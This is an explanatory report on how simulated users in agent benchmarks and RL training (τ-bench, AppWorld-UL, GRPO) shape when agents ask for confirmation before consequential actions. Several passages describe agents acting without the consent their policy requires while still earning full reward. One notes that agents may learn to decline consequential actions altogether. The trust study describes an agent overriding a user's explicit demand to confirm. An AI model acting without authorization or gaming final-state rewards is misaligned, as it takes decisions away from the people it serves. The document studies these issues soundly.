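# Simulated users in agent training and the confirmation habits they teach

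## What a simulated user does in an agent's training environment

A simulated user is a program that plays the part of the person an AI agent serves while developers train or test the agent. The agent is a language model that can call tools, which are functions that look up a booking, cancel an order or edit a file. Much of the work developers want agents to do involves a person who knows what they want, has facts the agent lacks and has the authority to say yes or no. In training, a script or a second language model often takes that person's place. When the agent asks "Shall I go ahead?", the simulated user replies, and the training process adjusts the agent according to how the whole conversation turned out. Over thousands of conversations, the simulated user's replies help determine when the agent asks for confirmation.

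### One cancelled flight

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test bed that much later work has borrowed. Its airline part has a database of 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent can reach the database only through 13 tools, six of which write to it. The environment's state, meaning everything that the agent's actions can change, consists of the database's contents and the simulated user's private instruction together with the conversation so far. The agent also works from a written airline policy. The simulated user sees the agent's messages but not its tool calls.

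In the example that Yao and colleagues use to introduce the benchmark, a customer wants to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles on the same day. The agent looks up the reservation and finds a basic economy ticket, which the policy does not allow anyone to change. But the customer booked it 21 hours ago, and the policy allows customers to cancel any reservation within 24 hours of booking. The agent explains this, proposes to cancel the ticket and book a new one, and asks whether to go ahead. The simulated user tells it to just cancel. The agent calls the cancellation tool, and the status in the database changes to "cancelled".

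In that reply, the customer approves half of what the agent proposed. If the agent had taken both steps without asking, it would have bought a ticket the customer did not want. Cancelling is a consequential action, meaning a tool call that changes something of value and is hard or impossible to undo. The airline policy requires the agent to list the details and get an explicit yes before making any update to a booking.

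A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, from the first user message to the end of the episode. At the end, the agent receives a reward, a number that scores the attempt. In τ-bench the reward is 1 if the final database matches the single correct outcome and the agent has told the user any facts the task calls for, and 0 otherwise. A final-state reward is one that comes from comparing the end result with the correct one. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can earn the full reward without asking for confirmation, even though its instructions require it to ask. If the customer would have said yes, the final database is the same whether or not the agent asks.

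### Confirmation requests, clarifying questions and permission prompts

The question about cancelling the ticket is a confirmation request, which asks the user to approve a specific action before the agent takes it. Some environments give these requests a fixed form. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) describes an environment in which each request consists of a message to the user and an explicit list of proposed actions.

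A clarifying question asks for information the agent lacks, before the agent has proposed an action. For example, the τ-bench airline policy requires the agent to find out why a user wants to cancel, and more than 24 hours after booking, whether the user can cancel may depend on the reason.

Real messages mix the two. In another τ-bench rollout, the agent is booking a trip from New York to Seattle. It lists the flights, the bags and a total of $255, then asks in a single sentence whether to proceed and how the customer would like to pay. The customer says yes and offers two travel certificates. The policy permits only one, so the agent works out a new split ($250 by certificate, $5 by card) and asks for confirmation again. The agent has now asked for confirmation twice for one tool call, and the second request is useful because the plan had changed since the first. Counting question marks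 is therefore a poor way to measure how much an agent checks.

To the user, a permission prompt looks similar to a question from the model, but the software around the model raises it without the model deciding to ask. In Claude Code, a programming agent from Anthropic, a user can attach an "ask" rule to a tool. Whenever the model tries to use that tool, say to run a shell command, the software halts the call and prompts the user to allow or refuse it. If the user picks "No" and types a comment, the software passes the comment to the model as the reason. A "No" without a comment ends the turn in the main conversation.

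People also answer the two differently. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the model presents for approval. The approval rate for prompts is therefore a bad guide to how people answer when the agent itself decides to ask them something. The prompts are also becoming rarer, because since August 2026 an automated check has replaced them by default in new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans.

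### How rollouts become habits

Reinforcement learning can teach an agent when to ask without anyone labeling the right moments. The agent attempts the same task several times. Because it samples its words at random from a probability distribution, it asks in some attempts and acts at once in others. The training system scores each attempt and adjusts the model's parameters to make the text in the better attempts more probable.

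In *MUA-RL*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o as the simulated user in this loop, playing the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks. The agent attempted each task eight times per pass, with a limit of 30 interaction turns, and received a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. Zhao and colleagues also dropped τ-bench's requirement that the agent tell the user certain facts, because they found that it made learning tool calls harder. After ordinary fine-tuning and then this training, their largest model's score rose from 23.5% to 45.4% on a revised version of the airline tasks. Its score rose much less, from 24.8% to 28.3%, on telecom tasks, which were not used in the reinforcement learning.

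Their training algorithm was group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced for mathematics problems. Earlier methods trained a second model to predict how well an attempt was likely to go, and used the prediction as a baseline. GRPO does away with the second model and compares each attempt with its siblings:

A = (R − group mean) / group spread

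R is the reward of one rollout, the group is the set of rollouts for the same task, and the spread is the standard deviation of their rewards. The result, A, is the advantage. Training raises the probability of the text the agent produced in that rollout if A is positive and lowers it if A is negative. The same A applies to every token (a word or piece of a word) the agent wrote, from its greeting to its last tool call.

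Suppose a customer has two reservations and wants one of them cancelled, and the agent makes four attempts.

| Rollout | What the agent does | R | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks which reservation, states the cancellation, gets a yes, cancels the right one | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | Does the same, but asks for a second yes straight after the first | 1 | +1 |
| 3 | Asks nothing and cancels the wrong one | 0 | −1 |
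| 4 | Asks which reservation, gets the answer, cancels the wrong one anyway | 0 | −1 |

The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so each advantage is +1 or −1. In rollout 2, the pointless second request for a yes gets an advantage of +1, the same as the question that identified the reservation. In rollout 4, that useful question gets −1 because of a mistake the agent made afterwards. If all four attempts had succeeded, every advantage would be zero and the agent would learn nothing from the group, even if it had asked once in one attempt and five times in another.

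Over many groups, GRPO can separate good questions from bad ones. "Which reservation?" will appear more often in successes than in failures, so its average credit is positive. The redundant second request appears about equally in both, so its average credit is near zero. Training therefore doesn't consistently encourage or discourage the redundant request unless the reward penalizes asking. In a finite run, though, chance can make the habit somewhat more or less common.

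Researchers who work on long tasks now treat this shared credit as a defect. *PBSD* (2026) calls it inadequate for search agents, because their turns contribute very unequally. *TRACE* (2026) likewise objects that one advantage per rollout does not distinguish turns that found the decisive evidence from turns that added redundant context or threw away an answer the agent already had. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) uses a variant that counts each rollout once per turn when it computes the mean, so long conversations weigh more, but every token within a rollout still gets the same advantage.

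*AgentOPSD* (Li, 2026) addresses this problem by reweighting the credit each turn receives. The model computes the probability of each of its actions twice, with and without a hint in its context about how to do the task. Actions that the hint makes more probable count as evidence of progress, and a running estimate of success uses that evidence to set each turn's share of the credit. On ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 89.1% success, against 81.2% with plain GRPO. Its success rate fell by 0.54 percentage points for each extra turn a task needed, compared with 2.91 for GRPO, though Li fitted those lines to just six types of task. ALFWorld has no user to question, so these results are only indirect evidence about confirmation requests. The reweighting also never changes the sign of the credit, so a useless question in a successful rollout would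 still earn some credit, though less.

### Why a program plays the user

Users are simulated mostly because training takes so many conversations. Zhao and colleagues' experiment used 165 tasks, with eight attempts at each and 25 passes through the data, which called for about 33,000 conversations. If each took a person ten minutes, one training run would take 5,500 hours of work. Yao and colleagues put the cost of simulating the user with GPT-4 at $0.23 per retail task. At that rate, 33,000 conversations would cost under $8,000.

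*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) lists reproducibility, cost and scale as reasons to simulate users. GRPO nearly requires reproducibility because it compares several attempts at the same task from the same starting point. A simulator can start each attempt afresh from its instruction, whereas a person who has already explained seven times which flight to cancel will behave differently the eighth time. A transcript of a real conversation would cost even less than a simulator, but it can't replace one because nobody knows in advance what the agent will ask. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) adds safety as a reason, since simulation spares people from dealing with a half-trained model. An agent in early training will cancel the wrong reservation many times, but in simulation those mistakes affect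 only a copy of a database.

### The user as part of the environment

The training algorithm treats the simulated user as part of the agent's environment, like the database, rather than as the agent's partner. Zhao and colleagues exclude the user's messages from the calculation that updates the model, just as they exclude the results of tool calls, so the agent reads both but isn't trained to produce either. To the agent, a customer's "yes" and a database's "status: cancelled" are both text that arrives after it has acted.

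Suh and colleagues describe this in terms of reinforcement learning, where a transition function determines what state follows an action. In a conversation, they write, the user is that function. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models that predict the results of an agent's actions, likewise groups a user's reply with web pages, terminal output and responses from other software. In τ-bench's environment, however, a tool call changes the database through fixed program code and always has the same effect, whereas a language model samples the user's next message, which can vary from run to run. The simulated user also ends the episode by sending a stop marker.

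Phan and colleagues freeze their simulator before they train an agent against it, so only the agent changes. The agent can learn to rely on any regularities in the simulator's behaviour. Under the instruction for the Seattle trip, the simulated customer "will not say anything that is not asked". The agent can learn some of what it needs only by asking clarifying questions, so training will favour them. If the simulator instead gave every detail in its first message, those questions would add nothing to the reward. Similarly, if the simulator approves whatever the agent proposes, asking for confirmation can never change the final database, even when the proposal is wrong.

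Suh and colleagues expect this to cause problems when the simulator is an ordinary assistant model prompted to act as a user. Such models tend to reply predictably, while people rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and lose their temper. An agent trained only with these models may learn habits that don't suit real users. Their experiments cover open-ended chat rather than tasks such as cancelling bookings, but the argument does not depend on the task.

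An agent's readiness to check with its user therefore depends partly on the simulator it trained against. The question is which properties of the simulated user lead an agent to check sensibly before a consequential action, which lead it to ask needlessly, and which lead it to avoid the decision, either by never asking or by never attempting anything that needs approval. Few experiments have measured confirmation requests separately, so part of the answer must come from work on clarifying questions and general task success, where the same mechanism operates, but often without the stakes of a wrong "yes".

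## How simulated users answer a confirmation request

Suppose an agent asks a customer, "Shall I exchange your desk lamp for this one?" A sensible answer depends on what the customer wants and what the agent is about to do. Simulated users vary in how much information they have about either, and the simplest kind gives replies that don't depend on the question.

### Messages written in advance

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard is a public test of how well models call tools. In its third version, BFCL v3, the simulated user is a list of messages. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the program reveals these messages one step at a time in a fixed order, whatever the agent writes in between. The user's side is therefore the same in every run, and the conversation ends when the list runs out.

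An agent that asks this user for approval gets the next message on the list, which may be unrelated to the request. In training, such an agent could never gain anything by asking, and it could lose the reward if it held back a correct action while waiting for a yes.

### A language model with a scenario to play

τ-bench gives its simulated user far more freedom. The private instruction that Yao and colleagues gave GPT-4 describes a scenario (who the customer is, what they want, how they talk), and the model improvises the customer's messages from it. They set the temperature, which controls how random a model's wording is, to 1 for the customer and 0 for the agent. The customer ends the conversation unless the agent first uses up its limit of 30 actions.

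*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the successor to τ-bench, includes the general guidelines that its simulated customers receive along with the scenario. The model playing the customer must write one message at a time, follow the scenario strictly and treat anything not in it as unknown. It should paraphrase, and wait for the agent to ask before giving information. It ends the conversation with one of three markers, for a satisfied goal, a transfer to another agent, or a situation the scenario doesn't cover.

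The guidelines contain no rule about confirmation requests, so the simulated user's answer depends on the scenario if it covers the point, and otherwise on the language model's default behavior. In one scenario, a retail customer wants to cancel an order only if the refund can go to a gift card, and is instructed to drop the request if it can't. In another, an airline customer will pay up to $500 for two seats but will book only one if the price is higher. Either customer may well refuse if the agent proposes the wrong thing.

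In one τ-bench retail scenario, the outcome depends on whether the agent asks for confirmation. A customer named Mei Kovacs asks to exchange a water bottle and a desk lamp, but her instruction adds, "If the agent asks for confirmation, only exchange the desk lamp." The correct final database has a new lamp and the old bottle. An agent that asks will learn that she has changed her mind, while one that exchanges both items without asking gets a reward of 0. A reward based on the final database state can therefore favour asking if the scenario makes the customer's answer differ from the original request.

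### What enforces the rule to ask

Most τ-bench scenarios have no such twist, so little besides the agent's instructions makes it ask for confirmation. The retail policy has the same confirmation rule as the airline one, and Yao and colleagues repeat it in the exchange tool's description, which the agent also reads. But the tool's code has no input for the customer's consent. It checks that the order exists, the customer has received it, the new items are in stock and the payment method is valid, then makes the exchange.

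The reward doesn't check for consent either, and an experiment by Yao and colleagues suggests that the score in retail depends little on the policy. When they deleted the entire policy document, including the rule to confirm, from the agent's prompt, GPT-4o's success rate in retail fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%. In the airline domain, where the rules are more arbitrary, it fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. This is weak evidence about confirmation in particular, because at least one tool description still included the rule and Yao and colleagues didn't count how often the agent asked for confirmation.

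τ²-bench offers more ways to score a task. A task can require, for example, that the conversation satisfy a condition written in plain language, and "the agent obtained a yes before cancelling" would be a natural one to add. The new telecom tasks don't use this option, however. They score only the final state.

### How a freely prompted customer gets it wrong

In the lamp task rollout that Yao and colleagues print, the agent asks for confirmation, but the simulated user approves the wrong lamp. The user, Mei Kovacs, has a lamp with medium brightness and wants a dimmer one. The agent offers her two lamps that run from a wall socket, one with medium brightness and one with low. She picks the medium one. The agent then lists her old lamp and the new one, both with "Brightness: Medium", and asks for a yes or no. She says yes, and the task fails.

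The message the customer was answering contained all the information she needed to object. Yao and colleagues attribute such lapses to limits in the language model's reasoning, memory or attention to its instructions. They also argue that real customers are sometimes careless, and that the agent has to cope with them.

In a second failure, which has a different cause, Yusuf Rossi wants to exchange a keyboard and a thermostat from the same order, but the policy allows only one exchange per order. The agent describes the keyboard exchange accurately and asks for approval, without mentioning that this will use up the only exchange. He approves, and when the agent later tries to exchange the thermostat, the tool returns an error. More care would not have helped him, because a τ-bench customer sees neither the policy nor the tool call. A customer's approval therefore covers only the agent's description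 of the action.

Estimates of how often simulated customers go wrong depend heavily on what researchers count. Yao and colleagues examined 50 failed airline conversations for each of four ways of prompting the customer, such as having it reason before replying or having a second model check its reply. They blamed the customer for 2% to 4% of the failures. Barres and colleagues later studied both failed and successful conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both customer and agent, with two annotators reading each one. They found customer errors in 47% of the airline conversations and 40% of the retail ones. Most of these errors were harmless, but they made the task impossible to complete in 13% of airline conversations and 12% of retail ones.

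The two sets of figures aren't comparable, because one is a share of failures and the other is a share of all conversations. Neither measures how often simulated customers answer confirmation requests wrongly. The annotators checked whether each message followed the guidelines and the scenario, used tools correctly and read naturally. They didn't separately count the times a simulated customer approved an action it should have refused.

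### Customers who can act for themselves

In τ²-bench's telecom tasks, the customer has tools, like the agent. Fifteen of them read the state of a simulated phone, and the other 15 change it. The agent can look up an account or enable roaming from its end, but only the customer can switch off airplane mode or reseat the SIM card.

Consent works differently when the simulated user can call tools. In one example, a customer has no service. The agent asks him to turn airplane mode off, he calls the tool that does it, and its output shows that the mode is off but there is still no signal. He passes this on to the agent, which can't see his tool calls. The agent never asks "Shall I go ahead?" because the customer, who would give permission, is the one who acts. The guidelines allow him to use a tool only when the agent has asked him to, and if the agent requests several steps at once, he must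 insist on taking them one at a time.

The agent still needs the user's permission for actions it takes itself, and the scenario again specifies what the user will agree to. In one scenario, the customer is willing to buy 2 GB of extra data but doesn't want to change plan.

The annotators found errors in only 16% of the telecom conversations, and errors that blocked the task in 6%. Barres and colleagues attribute this to the tools, which tie the customer's reports to a definite state of the phone. That is plausible, but they also built the telecom scenarios in a new way, by combining small problems automatically, which may explain part of the improvement. The improvement is also in what the customer reports and does, and accurately seeing "no signal" on the phone doesn't help him judge whether the agent should change his plan.

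### What the 2026 release corrected

A simulated customer that behaves perfectly can still teach the wrong lesson if the task's answer key is wrong. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) audited every airline and retail task in τ-bench and judged that 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 retail ones lacked necessary detail. In one type of case, the instruction has the customer pay with "the credit card" when there are two on file and the answer key accepts only one. The agent is right to ask which card to use, but the simulated customer hasn't been told and has to guess, so the agent's reward depends partly on luck.

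Other answer keys conflicted with the policy. In one airline task, the key cancelled a reservation and booked a new one, even though the policy permits cancellation only after the agent has checked eligibility and the customer has agreed. An agent that left the reservation alone because the customer hadn't agreed would have scored 0 until Cuadron and colleagues removed the automatic cancellation from the key. They estimated that such faults capped scores at roughly 70% in the airline domain and 92% in retail. Princeton HAL keeps only 26 of the 50 airline tasks, according to its *Benchmark* page.

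Sierra, the company that maintains τ-bench, adopted many of the corrections in τ³-bench, which Barres dates to 18 March 2026. According to Sierra's *τ³-Bench* announcement (2026), the corrections came from outside audits, especially Amazon's, and from contributors including Anthropic. The project's code repository lists more than 75 fixes. The maintainers removed incorrect expected actions, clarified ambiguous instructions, fixed impossible constraints and added missing fallback behaviours. These changes should make the simulated customer's answers less arbitrary. They don't add a general check that the agent obtained consent, and success on the release's new banking tasks still depends on whether the agent made the right updates to a database.

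The release also added spoken conversations, where a confirmation can fail in a new way. Sierra describes a customer who says "yes" to a cancellation over a noisy line. The agent doesn't hear it, so it asks again, and then again. In a transcript, this would look like a bad habit of repeating itself, even though the agent hasn't received an answer.

### Showing the customer the actual call

Cuadron and colleagues also tested a safeguard that narrows the gap between what the agent describes and what it does. Before the agent makes a tool call that changes something, a second model intercepts the call, describes it in plain language with its preconditions and intended effects, and asks the customer to confirm. The customer, played by Claude Sonnet 4, still doesn't see the call itself, but the description is now based on the call rather than the agent's account of its plans. These calls make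 up 14% to 18% of an agent's steps, so the customer answers roughly one extra question every six turns.

On the corrected airline tasks, this check raised the success rate of Qwen3-Thinking-235B, an open-weight model, from 58.0% to 68.7%. A written reminder of the relevant rules just before the call helped about as much (68.0%), and the two together raised the rate to 78.7%. In retail, the check alone raised the rate from 66.9% to 80.5%, but adding the reminder lowered it to 77.7%.

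This is some of the most direct evidence that asking a τ-bench customer for confirmation can be worthwhile. It doesn't show whether the customer caught the agent's mistakes or the agent caught its own on reading a plain restatement of the call. Repeating the experiment with a customer who approves everything would separate the two. The design would also let through a different wrong call made in response to a refusal, because the system executes the agent's next action after the customer's reply without a further check. It does this to prevent endless rounds of confirmation.

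The experiment took place at test time, with no training. Cuadron and colleagues suggest that future training could build the same caution into the agent itself.

### A customer with a list of answers

Chen and colleagues designed a simulated user that is neither fully scripted nor free to improvise. Their benchmark, AppWorld-UL, has 516 tasks in a simulated world of nine everyday apps, including versions of Amazon, Gmail, Spotify and Venmo. The simulated user is a language model that receives the task, the conversation so far and a set of question-and-answer pairs. When the agent asks a question by calling a messaging function, the model identifies which pair, if any, matches it, then paraphrases that pair's answer. The model is shown the agent's message but not the agent's other calls. It replies only when the agent messages it, so it can't steer the conversation or end it.

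If a question matches no pair, the simulated user deflects it with something like "Please decide it yourself". That is a reasonable answer to a clarifying question, and many people would give it. It is riskier as an answer to an unforeseen confirmation request. An agent that asks "This can't be undone, shall I proceed?" and is told "decide it yourself" could fairly take that as permission, although nobody has considered whether the action is right.

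ToolSandbox, an earlier benchmark, also restricts what its simulated user knows. Chen and colleagues object that its environment is small and requires only a few kinds of interaction.

#### How the confirmation tasks work

Chen and colleagues started with 34 types of task that an agent could complete alone, and altered each in three ways. In one version, they removed a detail so that the agent has to ask a clarifying question. In another, they made the goal impossible as stated. In the third, they raised the stakes of a previously harmless action, for instance by sharply increasing a price or making a step irreversible. The agent should notice this and seek approval, and the list of answers contains the user's decision. The three changes produced 102 tasks each, and combinations of them produced the other 210.

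Judging by the published examples, many of the confirmation tasks tell the agent when to ask, so they test something narrower than whether it recognizes the stakes. In one task, the user wants to return some recent purchases and tells the agent to check with them first if anything is gift-wrapped. When the agent asks about the two gift-wrapped items, the user decides to keep the hiking socks and return the ukulele. An agent can do well here by remembering the user's condition, without judging for itself that returning a gift might be a mistake.

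A strength of the example is that the user sometimes says no. In another task, the user has forgotten to invite one coworker to a party and asks the agent to confirm who it was. There are five candidates, and the right answer is no for four of them. In a third task, by contrast, the agent has to order a coffee maker, and nothing about the choice calls for approval. The list includes a question the agent shouldn't ask, with the reply that there is no need to confirm.

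#### Results

Chen and colleagues tested each model both as a code agent, which writes short programs that call the apps, and as a function-calling agent, which makes calls one by one. Their main score counts a task as solved only if the final state is correct and the agent has asked every required question. A code agent running Claude Opus 4.7 did best overall, solving 48.6% of the 516 tasks. It scored 30.2% on a stricter measure, which requires an agent to solve every variant of a task.

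The table gives the results for the confirmation tasks, with the clarification tasks for comparison. Recall is the share of required questions that the agent asked. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that matched something on the user's list.

| Model | Confirmation tasks solved, code agent | Confirmation tasks solved, function-calling agent | Clarification tasks solved, code agent | Recall on confirmation tasks, code agent | Precision on confirmation tasks, code agent |
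|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 67.7% | 43.1% | 33.3% | 75.6% | 72.0% |
| GLM 5.1 | 66.7% | not reported | 36.3% | 76.6% | 72.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 60.8% | 36.3% | 50.0% | 75.1% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.8% | 36.3% | 38.2% | 75.1% | 69.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 50.0% | 29.4% | 28.4% | 77.5% | 71.5% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 48.0% | 39.2% | 25.5% | 75.1% | 71.1% |

Every code agent did better on confirmation than on clarification. A likely reason is that the instructions specify when to confirm, while an agent has to discover a missing detail for itself. The code agents had similar recall in asking for confirmation, between 75% and 78%, but the share of tasks they solved ranged from 48% to 68%. Most of that difference must come from something other than asking, such as whether they acted correctly on the reply. Chen and colleagues describe agents that got a clear answer and then forgot an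 earlier part of the task.

Across all task types, code agents asked 100% of the required questions on the tasks they completed, with a precision of 80% to 91%. On the tasks they failed, they asked 37% to 40% of the required questions, with a precision of 40% to 47%. Chen and colleagues designed the tasks so that an agent needs the answers to succeed, so a correlation between asking and success is expected and shouldn't be given much weight.

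Their experiment with the user's knowledge is more informative. With GPT-5.5 as the code agent, they compared the normal user with one who refused to tell the agent anything, and with a version in which the agent had all the answers from the start. The success rates over all tasks were 41.8%, 12.8% and 78.1%. For the confirmation tasks alone they were 58.8%, 22.6% and 76.5%. So GPT-5.5 reached the correct final state in more than a fifth of the confirmation tasks with no help from the user. (The first figure in each set uses a slightly harsher score, because the agent also has to have asked the right questions.)

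Chen and colleagues read 312 of the simulated user's replies and found 4 (1.3%) that a person with the same information would not have given. When GPT-4.1 or GPT-5 played the user instead, GPT-5.5's overall score moved only to 39.2% or 44.5%, respectively. These checks show that the simulated user sticks to its list, but they don't show whether real people would answer from such a list.

The main score penalizes an agent for failing to ask necessary questions but not for asking superfluous ones. Chen and colleagues chose this because they couldn't list every question a sensible agent might ask, and didn't want to penalize an agent for asking one they had missed. That is defensible for a test, but as a training reward it would encourage agents to ask too many questions, since an agent could ask every conceivable question without lowering its score. Even without such training, between 31% and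 40% of the code agents' questions matched nothing on the user's list.

### Users who don't cooperate

*Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) argues that existing simulators show only cooperative behaviour, and introduces one that requests services the agent can't provide, goes off topic, gets impatient and sends incomplete messages. It still gives the agent all the information the task requires, so the task can still be completed. On τ-bench and an older collection of dialogues called MultiWOZ, leading agents did significantly worse with these users and made up more facts.

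Incomplete messages matter most for confirmation, because an agent that gets half a sentence in reply has to decide whether it has permission. But withholding approval is a separate kind of non-cooperation, since a user can be rude and rambling and still approve every request.

τ²-bench takes a milder approach with personas. Its "hard" customer is a 64-year-old retired librarian who shares information only when asked, and who worries that rebooting her phone will delete the photos of her grandchildren. Agents tended to do worse with her than with an easygoing office administrator. More surprisingly, they did no better, and sometimes worse, with customers who had no persona at all. So leaving a simulated user's temperament unspecified doesn't make it an easy customer.

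### From testing to training

Developers also train agents with the same simulators, as Zhao and colleagues did with τ-bench's. Sierra's repository now includes a standard interface for reinforcement learning, with separate sets of tasks for training and testing, so developers can train agents directly against its simulated customers.

Simulated customers also produce conversations for agents to imitate. Barres and colleagues describe APIGen-MT, a system that first plans a sequence of tool calls and then simulates a conversation that leads to them. If the conversation keeps to the plan, the agent proposes only planned actions, and the customer has no reason to refuse. An agent trained on such conversations would see approval requests being granted, but would rarely see a refusal or how to respond to one.

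The designs compare as follows.

| Design | What the user has to go on | How it answers "Shall I go ahead?" | What it knows of the action | Who ends the conversation | Characteristic failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL v3 | A fixed list of messages | Sends the next message regardless | Nothing | The list runs out | Can't say yes or no |
| τ-bench | A scenario and the conversation | Improvises within the scenario | The agent's description | The user, or a limit on actions | Approves a wrong or incomplete proposal |
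| τ²-bench, telecom | The same, plus tools for its own phone | Improvises, or takes the step itself | The agent's description and the state of the phone | The user | Fewer errors, but no better view of the agent's own actions |
| τ-bench with Cuadron and colleagues' check | A scenario and the conversation | Improvises within the scenario | A second model's summary of the actual call | The user, or a limit on turns | A revised call after a refusal goes unchecked |
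| AppWorld-UL | The task, the conversation and a list of answers | Gives the matching answer or deflects | The agent's message | The agent | "Decide it yourself" can pass for permission |

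## How often the simulated user says yes, and what a yes is worth

A competent agent rarely proposes a wrong action, so a simulated user that approves everything and one that approves only correct actions can have nearly the same approval rate. An agent in training gains nothing by asking the first for confirmation, but asking the second can prevent a serious mistake.

### When asking beats acting

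Suppose an agent has settled on an action, such as cancelling a reservation, and can either take it at once or first ask "Shall I go ahead?" The better choice depends on six quantities:

- q, the chance that the planned action is wrong
- L, the loss if the agent carries out a wrong action
- V, the value of a right action
- c, the cost of asking
- d, the detection rate, which is the probability that the user objects when the proposed action is wrong
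- f, the false refusal rate, which is the probability that the user objects when the proposed action is right

An agent that acts at once gains V with probability 1 − q and loses L with probability q:

value of acting = (1 − q)·V − q·L

An agent that asks pays c whatever the answer. A right action now goes ahead only if the user doesn't refuse it, and a wrong one only if the user misses the error:

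value of asking = (1 − q)·(1 − f)·V − q·(1 − d)·L − c

Subtracting the first from the second shows that asking is better when

q·d·L > (1 − q)·f·V + c

The left side is the loss that the user's objections prevent. The right side is the value of the good actions the user blocks by mistake, plus the penalty for asking. Dividing both sides by q·d gives the asking threshold, the possible loss above which asking is worth more than acting.

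If an agent is wrong 2% of the time (q = 0.02), the user refuses 3% of right actions (f = 0.03), a right action is worth 10 and a question subtracts 1 (c = 1), the right side is 0.294 + 1 = 1.294. If the user catches every wrong action, the threshold is about 65, so asking is worthwhile when the loss from a mistake is at least about 6.5 times the value of a right action. The threshold rises to 476 if the user catches 13.6% of wrong actions, and to 1,294 at 5%. Both low rates come from a study of real people, described below. A simulator that always agrees has d = f = 0, so every question loses c, however large the loss from a mistake.

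Decision theorists call this kind of calculation the value of information, and robotics researchers use it too. *CATWAY* (2026) sets cost-based thresholds for when a robot should execute, ask about or refuse a command. With its example costs, a robot that knows a command is either clear or unsafe should execute it only if the chance that it is unsafe is below 1 in 19.

Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, consider a robot that has failed at a task and can either act on its own diagnosis or ask a person what went wrong. Its question is closer to a clarifying question than to a confirmation request, because a good answer identifies the cause and therefore the right repair. The robot receives a penalty of 1 for a correct repair, 10 more for a wrong one, and 3 for asking. A scripted stand-in for the person answers correctly 80% of the time, unhelpfully 15% and wrongly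 5%. A robot whose own diagnoses are right 40% of the time should ask, since its expected penalty is 5.4 if it asks and 7.0 if it acts. At 80% it should act, since its expected penalty is 3.0 if it acts and 4.8 if it asks. Pathak and Krishna made the stand-in fallible on purpose, because a perfect one would bias the experiment toward asking. A simulated user that catches every error would similarly bias an experiment toward confirmation requests.

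### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that an objection prevents the whole loss and that a refused action earns nothing, but either assumption can be wrong. When the simulated customer Mei Kovacs answers a confirmation request by asking to exchange only the lamp, the agent can then make the right exchange. If every caught error led to the right action, each catch would also earn V, and the threshold for a perfect detector would fall from 65 to 55. If the agent could persuade users who had wrongly refused, it would lose less from false refusals. But an objection can also lead to a second wrong action, and then it prevents less than the whole loss.

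The formula also uses the same d for every kind of mistake. In the keyboard example, Yusuf Rossi could not have known that approving one exchange would rule out another, so his detection rate for that error was zero. The agent also has to know q to use the formula. Pathak and Krishna tested six vision-language models and found that the models' stated confidence did not predict whether a diagnosis was correct. They recommend basing the decision to ask on measured accuracy instead.

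A final-state reward such as τ-bench's changes the calculation considerably because it has no counterpart to L. A mistake that would cost a real customer thousands of dollars counts the same as a trivial one. An agent that cancels the wrong reservation scores 0, and so does one that should have cancelled a reservation and did nothing. Unless doing nothing is correct, a user's objection helps only if the agent then reaches the right outcome. Suppose it always does, the user catches every error, and asking carries no penalty. With q = 0.02 and f = 0.03, asking would still lower the average score, gaining 0.020 from corrected errors and losing 0.029 from right actions that the user permanently refused.

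#### When declining is better than asking

Besides acting or asking, the agent can decline to act, which earns nothing and risks nothing. Asking is then worthwhile only if it beats both alternatives. In the example with d = 0.136, asking beats acting when L is above about 476 but beats declining only when L is below about 492. Above 492, the user misses so many errors that even an approved action is not worth the risk. With d = 0.05, asking is never the best choice. The agent should act if L is below 490 and decline if it is above that.

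Asking can be the best choice at some level of stakes only if the detection rate d exceeds the false refusal rate f by more than c / ((1 − q)·V), which is about 0.10 here. The user with d = 0.136 and f = 0.03 barely meets this condition.

*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proves a similar result for agents that can verify a remembered fact before relying on it. An imperfect check is worth making only in a middle range of stakes. Above that range, the agent would be unwilling to act whatever the check showed, so checking is a waste. An inattentive user can therefore give an agent reason to avoid consequential actions as well as reason not to ask about them.

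### Whether consent has a value of its own

The formula counts catching mistakes as the only benefit of asking a question. One can object that people are entitled to decide what happens to their money and bookings, even when the agent has guessed correctly. On this view, an agent that cancels the right flight without permission has still wronged the customer, although the database is correct.

Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Service Agents*, build this view into their model. They allow that a question may have value as a courtesy or a commitment, but they treat authorization as a limit on what the agent may do. An agent that doesn't know whether it has permission may ask but may not act, however valuable the action would be. A penalty for acting without permission would be weaker, because a large enough benefit could outweigh it.

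Some evidence suggests that people care about being asked. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* reports a study in which 30 students and professionals read logs of an agent's work over a simulated week. In one log, a user taking a language class tells the agent always to get confirmation before adding a review session to the calendar. On one day it asks first, and on another it adds a suitable session without asking. Across the logs, participants' trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale when the agent went from respecting the user's wishes to overriding them, even though the outcomes were correct. It rose by only 1.27 points when the agent changed back. But participants were judging someone else's agent, and the user in this example had explicitly demanded confirmation, so the result is better evidence that people dislike an agent breaking its instructions than that they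 want it to ask when they have said nothing about it.

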